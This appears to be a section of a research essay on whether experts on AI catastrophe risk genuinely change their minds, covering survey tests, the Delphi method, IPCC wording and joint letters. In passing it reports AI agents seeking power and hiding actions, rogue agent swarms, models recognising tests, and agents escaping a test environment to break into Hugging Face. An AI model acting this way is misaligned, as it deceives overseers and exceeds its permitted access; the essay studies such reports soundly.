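Suppose Alice put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% last year and Bob put it at 2%, and both now say 8%. There are several ways to check whether they learned something.

If "Alice" and "Bob" stand for the averages of two camps, a smaller gap between them is evidence of convergence only if the same people answered both times. Even then, those people may have copied each other.

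The next step is to ask the researchers which argument or event changed their minds. If Alice says that everyone she respects is now at 8%, she has deferred to them. But people often don't know why they changed their minds, and they may prefer to give a respectable reason. One way to check a reason is to test it in reverse. If Alice became less worried because governments passed new rules, she should become more worried if governments repeal those rules.

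When a researcher says an event changed her mind, her reason is more convincing if she wrote down beforehand that such an event would move her, and by roughly how much, since she can't have invented it afterwards. But an honest change of mind can easily fail this test, because the most important developments are often ones that nobody thought to list.

A change of mind about the risk should also show up in the beliefs behind it. Last year, Alice thought there was an 80% chance of very powerful AI this century and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it came, while Bob said 40% and 5%. These are three ways they could now both be at 8%:

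| | Powerful AI | Catastrophe if it comes | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, if they really agree | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Bob, if he agrees with Alice only by coincidence | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Alice, if she only gave way on the headline number | 80% | 25% | 20% |

In the last row, Alice says 8% but her other answers still imply 20%. Someone who knows a researcher will make this comparison can adjust the other answers to fit, so the comparison works best if the researcher asks the questions in separate surveys.

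An anonymous survey can show whether people privately believe what they say in public. The geneticists of 1956 would probably have failed this test. In a small field, respondents may fear that someone will recognise them, but a coin toss can protect them. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 out of 100 say "yes" when asked whether they privately disagree with their public position, about 50 of them said it because their coin landed heads. The other ten or so come from the 50 who answered truthfully, so about 20% disagree. This method makes the estimate less precise, and with 100 people, chance could easily shift that 20% by nearly 20 points either way.

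The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test, in which people argue for the other side's view and its real supporters try to spot the impostors. If Alice can't pass as a sceptic, she probably didn't become less worried because of the sceptics' arguments. Judges need to see many pairs of one sceptic and one impostor, because they will be right half the time by guessing. If they pick out the genuine sceptic in 15 of 20 pairs, the impostors are probably failing. However, people can pass without being persuaded, as a good barrister could, and Alice could fail but still have become less worried for a good reason, such as a new experiment.

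The most direct test for attrition is to ask people who left or went quiet why they did. But the people whose answers matter most are the least likely to reply, and "I was too busy" may be a polite way to avoid giving the real reason.

Finally, Alice's answers shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose she said 20%, 17%, 14%, 11% and then 8% over five months, while her colleagues stayed at 8%. By the third month, her fourth answer was easy to guess. If she expected to end up at 8%, she should have moved there at once, because her credence should already reflect the changes she expects. This decline may mean that she was slowly giving in to her colleagues. It may also mean that she was slow to accept good evidence, or that each month without alarming news reassured her a little. Such gradual reassurance is reasonable if she also saw a small chance of news that would have raised her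 estimate a lot.

### Three cases

The tests can be applied to the 2023 project, to the rise in LEAP's forecasts of AI's effect on society, and to the warnings and shorter timelines of autumn 2026.

| Test | 2023 project | LEAP, 2025 to 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people moved | Yes | Yes | Yes for some well-known people, unknown for the field |
| They gave a reason | Five of the six concerned who moved | Unknown | Yes |
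| They had listed it beforehand | No | Unknown | Partly |
| Related beliefs moved too | Unknown | Unknown for risk | Timelines did, risk unclear |
| Private answers match public ones | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| They can state the other side's case | Mostly | Not tested | Not tested |
| People who left were asked why | All 22 accounted for | Unknown | Unknown |
| No predictable drift | Too few answers | Too few answers | Three changes, all towards earlier dates |

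### Why the concerned camp moved in 2023

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates of the risk gave the political response to AI as their reason, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote all three. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the right people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which they had hardly considered in their original estimate.

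These three participants' estimates fell by a combined 38 points. The average across all eleven concerned participants fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, a combined fall of about 51 points. The three therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the total fall, and one person, who halved their estimate, accounts for well over half of it. It would be misleading to say that the concerned camp as a whole moved towards the sceptics.

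Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the closest any of the six came to being persuaded by an argument about AI. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that stops short of one, and so may have been just as worried as before. The last gave no reason.

The three who cited politics responded to evidence, so their movement counts as convergence even though the sceptics' arguments didn't cause it. The evidence was also relevant to the dispute, because the camps disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. But the participants were still writing their cruxes when this happened, so they had no settled list to compare it with. The reverse test would be more useful now. If any of the three think governments have since lost interest, their estimates should have gone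 back up.

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (another participant's estimate rose only because of a typing error in the first answer). If the sceptics had been giving in to social pressure, more of them should have moved towards the concerned side.

### What LEAP's rise could mean

LEAP's superforecasters moved towards the experts, but copying can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' forecasts of AI's importance rose too. The superforecasters' forecasts may have risen further because, as Todd found, they had underestimated recent progress more. Asking each panellist for the main reason they changed a forecast would help to separate these explanations, though people who deferred might not realise it.

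### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2021 about how gradual AI progress would be, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI might soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligence within months. The second was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thought recent incidents had shown that agents trained this way might really seek power and hide what they had done.

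Two months later he gave further figures in lectures and a podcast interview, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, all reported. Together with the September figures, they show how easily readers could mistake a change of question for a change of mind:

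| When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within a year | 4% |
| September | The same within three years | 15% |
| November | AI takeover in the next year | About 10% |
| November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| November | A disastrous outcome, if developers press ahead as fast as they can | 50% |

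The first and third rows are close enough to compare. Between September and November, the one-year period moved forward by about ten weeks, into a time that Christiano considered more dangerous. On his September figures, that shift alone would raise his estimate from 4% to only about 4.4%. He therefore seems to have become more worried, unless the difference comes from the wording or from noise. He had warned in September that his numbers were neither precise nor stable.

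It is less clear whether he has become more worried overall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists a 46% estimate for him that isn't limited to the next few years. He could keep the same overall estimate but expect the danger sooner.

Christiano's reasons bear on his old disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had expected a sudden leap. In September, Christiano wrote that the first six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That sounds closer to Yudkowsky's view. But they had agreed on a question about how fast the world economy would double, and its answer is still unknown.

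The undated *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, describes a clearer change of mind. The researcher had expected language models to mature into an ordinary, limited technology, as earlier AI methods had. The researcher still thinks the models learn inefficiently, but no longer thinks this limits the danger much. Part of their evidence is a recent wave of incidents in which swarms of AI agents went rogue and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. The researcher thinks nobody would have predicted this from how the agents were trained.

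The researcher also argues that models now recognise tests so well that future tests will reveal almost nothing about how the models would behave if nobody could stop them. This could make later agreement harder. Good results would not reassure this researcher, just as Carol learned nothing when an AI system passed a safety test. But they would reassure a sceptic who still trusts such tests, so each new pass would move their views further apart.

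### One estimate behind many forecasts

In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal.

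Lifland and colleagues based the change on an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical speed, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario.

The change does well on two of the tests. The same people had published their earlier forecasts, and they could compare METR's estimate with the pace the scenario had set out in 2025. They had also already begun to use this kind of evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their favourite way to forecast the automation of coding was to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers.

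It does worse on Miller's condition about varied evidence, because one estimate about one company convinced all of them. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times, using the same calculation that gives 1.7 for the central estimate (2^0.8). The low end of that range would give little reason for alarm.

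Other people gave similar warnings in the same month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Some of these experts may have relied on METR's estimate or the AI Futures Project's forecast, so their warnings aren't necessarily new evidence. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines because of recent events when Christiano's interview came out. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that the interview added "further fuel" and that Christiano's words carried considerable weight. Because he disclosed this influence, readers can avoid counting Christiano's opinion twice.

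The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their forecasts forward by more than a year in April, slightly in August and by a lot in November. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of drift. Six in a row would agree about 3% of the time. The group had also moved its dates later before 2026, which breaks the run.

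### Who didn't move?

People who change their minds about extinction have an obvious reason to write about it, which people who see the same evidence and keep their views usually lack. Suppose 200 researchers read METR's estimate and 20 of them become more worried. If ten of those 20 say so in public and only nine of the other 180 say anything, more than half the researchers will seem to have become more worried, when only a tenth did.

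Public support for a warning has a similar problem. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported in September that leading figures had backed such a warning, but they may have held the same view for years. Christiano and Kokotajlo were already well known for taking the risk seriously before 2026. Their statements show that some concerned people became more concerned about the near future, which by itself would widen the gap between the camps.

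Sceptics' reactions would be more informative. The sceptics in the 2023 project said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the rogue agent swarms may qualify. Rosenberg and colleagues could ask the eleven sceptics whether the incidents count and whether their risk estimates have risen.

Even if sceptics accepted the shorter timelines, they might not accept the higher risk. If we treat Christiano's 10% and his one in three as parts of the same forecast, he thinks there is about a 30% chance of a takeover if such a powerful system arrives within the year. A sceptic who agrees with the one in three but thinks a takeover would then be only 1% likely would put the overall risk at about 0.3%, a thirtieth of Christiano's 10%, despite agreeing with him about timing.

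To find out whether the events of autumn 2026 brought the camps closer on risk, researchers would need estimates from the same sceptics and concerned people before and after those events, using the same date and definition of catastrophe. LEAP's May and June forecasts of catastrophe could serve as the earlier estimates. Panellists gave a separate forecast for each speed of progress, so a second round could show whether they changed their minds about how dangerous each speed would be, or only about how fast they expect progress to be.

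## What do joint statements and expert assessments establish?

Ministers and funders often see a single text that many experts wrote or signed, such as an assessment, a list of research priorities or an open letter, but they rarely get to compare the same researchers' estimates before and after an event. The drafters of such a text must turn divided opinion into sentences that everyone involved can accept. They may do this by changing people's minds, but they may also average the opinions, describe the split or leave out whatever people dispute.

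### Questionnaires in rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American defence research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963). In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires without discussing them with each other, and received selected information between rounds. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody has been able to check whether the final range was more accurate, and forecasts of extinction have the same problem.

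*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes three features of the method: participants answer anonymously, they see a summary of the group's answers before each new round, and the organisers report the group's view as a statistic. Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones, and famous ones change their minds without embarrassment. Dalkey also found that in most cases the answers moved closer together with every round, but this would happen whether participants were learning or just giving in to the group.

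The rules can put more pressure on some people than on others. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers ask anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it. Suppose a panel has 80 sceptics who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 20 concerned researchers who put it at 25%. Every answer in the middle half is then 0.1%, so only the concerned researchers have to justify their estimates. If the organisers had invited 20 sceptics and 80 concerned researchers, only the sceptics would have to. The choice of whom to invite therefore determines which camp bears the burden of proof, and the camps disagree about who should bear it.

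### Do the rounds improve the answers?

On questions with known answers, anonymous feedback usually makes a group's estimates modestly more accurate. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments in which students estimated facts of the kind found in an almanac. Anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate.

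How much people moved depended on how far they were from both the group's median and the truth. An invented example shows why distance from the truth matters. Five people guess 40, 60, 90, 100 and 110, so their average is 80 and their median is 90. After seeing the median, the two lowest move halfway towards it, to 65 and 75, and the average rises to 88. If the truth is 100, the group's error has fallen from 20 to 12. If the truth is 50, the error has grown from 30 to 38, because the people who moved were nearly right. Feedback helps when people who are badly wrong are also less sure of themselves. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "virtuous opinion change" for the kind of movement an organiser should want.

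Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, set out principles for running a Delphi, one of which is that organisers should share participants' reasons as well as their numbers. They counted twelve earlier studies in which Delphi did better than averaging separate answers, two in which it did worse, and two ties. But many of those studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists forecasting the distant future.

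Panellists also move towards what they think the group believes. In 1971 the education researchers Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported that they had given a panel false results that made an unpopular proposal look popular, and the panel then rated it above average. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that properly designed questionnaires should replace it. This seems too harsh given the later comparisons, but Sackman was right that a narrower spread of answers doesn't show that the answers are correct.

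Nobody knows whether the people who revise their estimates of AI risk the most are the ones who were most wrong. The 2022 forecasting tournament ended with something like a Delphi round, and the camps stayed far apart. A panel with less settled views might have converged, but an organiser would then have struggled to interpret the convergence.

The best-known Delphi study on AI risk is a 2026 survey of 272 experts, in which a catastrophe meant a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts considered 24 categories of risk and gave at least a 10% probability to catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to MIT Sloan, they put catastrophic risks far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. These results are a useful summary of the panel's views on harms well short of extinction. To judge whether the panel learned anything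 from the rounds, a reader would need to compare the experts' first and last answers, separately for those who stayed and those who left.

Organisers can also use the rounds to look for the strongest opposing views on a question instead of a consensus, as the information scientist Murray Turoff proposed in 1970 with his "policy Delphi". That would suit the dispute over AI better, and it resembles what the 2023 project did with its cruxes.

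### Describing a split

The International AI Safety Report describes where experts agree and disagree, without trying to settle on a single estimate of the risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report, about a hundred experts contribute to it, and some thirty governments nominate members of its advisory panel. The first edition, from January 2025, reported broad agreement that the AI of the time wasn't capable of escaping human control. Experts differed on the next several years. Some considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

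This description is honest and everyone can accept it, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. It would be equally true if the experts were split evenly among three views or if 90% of them held the same one. The writers could fix this by polling the contributors anonymously and publishing the share who hold each view, although the results would partly reflect whom the governments and the chair had picked.

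The second edition, from February 2026, still reported the disagreement but updated the facts relevant to it. It reported early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at a level that would make loss of control possible, and noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Carol and Dan disagreed about that last point, so an assessment can help people with a crux like theirs even if it takes no position on the main question.

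The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has fixed meanings for its words:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These terms wouldn't solve the problem for AI. At the end of the 2023 project, the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Both could sign a statement calling catastrophe "unlikely" even though their estimates differ 167-fold, but only the sceptic could sign one calling it "exceptionally unlikely".

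IPCC authors also rate how much evidence they have and how far experts agree. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, their guidance is to say so and not attach a probability. If the AI report followed the same rules, it would probably still give no number for loss of control, but it could usefully adopt the separate rating for agreement.

Readers can still misunderstand fixed terms. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports. Many took "very likely" to mean something well below 90%, and printing the numbers beside the words helped. Seeking consensus can also exclude the most alarming possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because its authors thought the science too unsettled.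 The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues objected that policymakers needed to know about that possibility. Research on extinction is nearly always about the tail of a distribution, so an assessment that kept only what all its authors accept would leave out most of the subject.

### Priorities without probabilities

In April 2025 more than a hundred researchers and officials from countries including the United States and China met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The organisers circulated a draft, collected comments and kept what had broad support. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use.

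Participants could agree on this without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a sceptic thinks a test for dangerous behaviour will almost certainly find nothing, and a concerned researcher thinks it will probably find something. Both can want the test developed, because each expects the result to support them. Competing companies and governments can also gain from sharing some safety research, as aircraft makers do by sharing information about accidents.

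The text is good evidence that these people think the topics are worth studying, but weak evidence about how they would divide a budget. Two researchers can agree that controlling highly capable systems belongs on the list even if one would spend 1% of the money on it and the other 60%.

### What does a signature show?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

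Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction could still sign this statement. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered disease. A superforecaster with those estimates could consistently sign, because they rank AI as the largest of the three dangers. Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9%, could sign too. A signature therefore shows little more than that the signer's credence is not practically zero.

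Other people may then use the signatures to support something the signers never agreed to. The campaign page *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction* puts the 2023 sentence directly under a demand to stop large training runs. It follows the sentence with a remark by Hinton that stopping might be quite sensible and one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind against moving fast and breaking things. Both men signed the sentence, but only Hinton's remark mentions stopping.

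*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, is more specific. Its signers say there is "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask for tools to set the pace of development, but don't yet ask anyone to use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language careful and slightly vague, but her headline called the letter a request for help with "an AI slowdown plan".

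Some signers left comments giving different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. Common knowledge here is the same idea as in Aumann's theorem. If every researcher privately worries about the pace but thinks the others don't, nobody speaks up, and a public list of signers can change that without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the problem real but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

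Who signs a letter also depends heavily on who is allowed to sign and who makes the effort. Imagine 10,000 employees, of whom 3,000 put the risk at 20% and 7,000 put it at 0.1%. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second sign, the letter gets 1,250 names, and 72% of them come from the first group, which is only 30% of the staff. The real letter was open only to employees of leading AI companies, who are less sceptical about self-improving AI than people at universities, according to the newsletter The Attack Surface.

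Some of the most worried people may also be missing from a statement's list of signatories. In March 2023 Yudkowsky refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. Anyone who took his absence as a sign that he thought the risk was low would have been wrong.

The number of signatures can't be used to track changes in opinion either. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures in July and 1,386 by September, but people seldom remove their names, so the count would have grown even if the average employee had become less worried over the summer.

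### Surveys that also count the noes

A survey has the advantage of recording people who disagree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners.

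That may be right, but the figure combines support for slowing, such as an extra month of testing before each release, with support for stopping, such as a worldwide ban. Whether the figure describes the field also depends on who received the invitation and how many replied.

This result can't be compared directly with the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, because the questions were different. In the 2024 survey, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour. Researchers can oppose top speed without wanting to go slower than now, so the difference between that 40% and the newer survey's figure of over half isn't evidence of a rise. Only 9% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought AI's risks outnumbered its benefits, so at least three-quarters of those who opposed full speed did not think so. Support for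 a slower pace therefore can't be used to infer a high estimate of the risk.

IST's survey of national security practitioners came closer to what a government needs, because it asked people to compare the probability of a catastrophe with their own threshold. Its answers may already be out of date. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that many respondents had recently revised their predictions, and that the incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models happened after the survey closed.

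### Opponents who write together

When people known to disagree sign a joint statement, they have less reason to settle for something bland, and what they accept deserves more notice from readers. In 2025 a joint article by both sides set out the common ground between *AI 2027* and its best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people would stay in control of it.

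The two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people shouldn't hand critical systems over to AI, and that governments should be able to see what companies are building. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improved itself, would be bad.

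The two sides accepted the same if-then statement and disagreed about whether the "if" would come true soon, which is real progress by the standard of double crux. Both also expected AI to master most existing benchmarks before long, so the benchmark results of 2026 can't be used to tell which side is right.

Despite this common ground, the two groups proposed different plans. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group behind *AI 2027* wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. On 10 November, the day that group moved its forecasts into 2027, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but didn't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expected people and organisations to set the pace, and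 saw a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their priorities were to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

Narayanan and Kapoor now seem to grant more about capabilities than many sceptics did a few years ago. The remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI automates research, and therefore whether the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks. This is much narrower than a dispute between believers and doubters, and researchers can study parts of it, such as how much faster a company progresses when AI does more of the work.

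### Agreeing on what to do

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the theory behind such texts in 1995, using the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a decision for different reasons. People may support a law protecting an endangered species because God made it, because it supports an ecosystem or because it might yield a medicine, and they can pass the law without settling which reason is right. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed agreements of this kind on AI policy, so that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could work together.

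The same approach works for people with different probabilities, within limits. An action is worth taking if its cost is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost < risk × share of the risk removed × loss from a catastrophe

Dividing by the last two terms gives the lowest risk at which the action pays. These costs and effects are invented:

| Action | Cost, as a share of the loss | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
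|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools to monitor and slow AI | 0.005% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Stop frontier training for years | 1% | 20% | 5% |

The median sceptic from 2023, who put the risk at 0.12%, should want the tools and reject the stop, while the median concerned participant, at 20%, should want both. They can sincerely sign the same letter about tools, and the sceptics who said that a 1% risk is high would have no trouble doing so. A government deciding about tools doesn't need to know which risk estimate is right.

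In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* opened with the words "Experts agree". According to The Next Web, the signers included the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years on extinction from AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed such fears. Their signatures show that people with very different views on extinction risk can object to the same company's conduct, but they don't establish what experts in general agree on.

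### When the choice becomes expensive

One objection to joint statements is that they postpone disagreement until someone has to accept specific obligations. Within about a year, signers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI were divided over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the statement, supported the bill, but OpenAI, whose chief executive had also signed, opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

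*Pacing the Frontier* may face a similar test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it in July. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused some of its model development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the US administration refused to back a pause. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competing incentives within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely even though rival companies' leaders were asking for one.

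The careful wording left room for disagreement about policy, as an argument on stage in November showed. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He could object to that surveillance at any level of risk, so two people who agreed on every probability might still have this argument.

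Researchers can accept this objection and still write joint texts, as long as they don't treat them as the end of the dispute. Tools for monitoring AI take years to build, so people who wait to agree on the risk before starting might not have them in time. Building the tools could also make the later choice easier, for example by showing whether inspectors can verify a pause without the surveillance that Hodak fears.

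Signers could also say in advance what would make them go further. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, suggests that researchers at the leading companies pledge to walk out if an agreed condition is met. It starts with a survey and considers which companies should count, including whether Western researchers would join a pledge that left out China. A promise to give up a job reveals more about someone's beliefs than a signature, though it is easy to make while the condition looks remote. Signers of a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* could similarly record, in private, the level of risk or kind of incident at which they would support an actual slowdown. The organisers could then publish the spread of answers before anyone had to make the choice.
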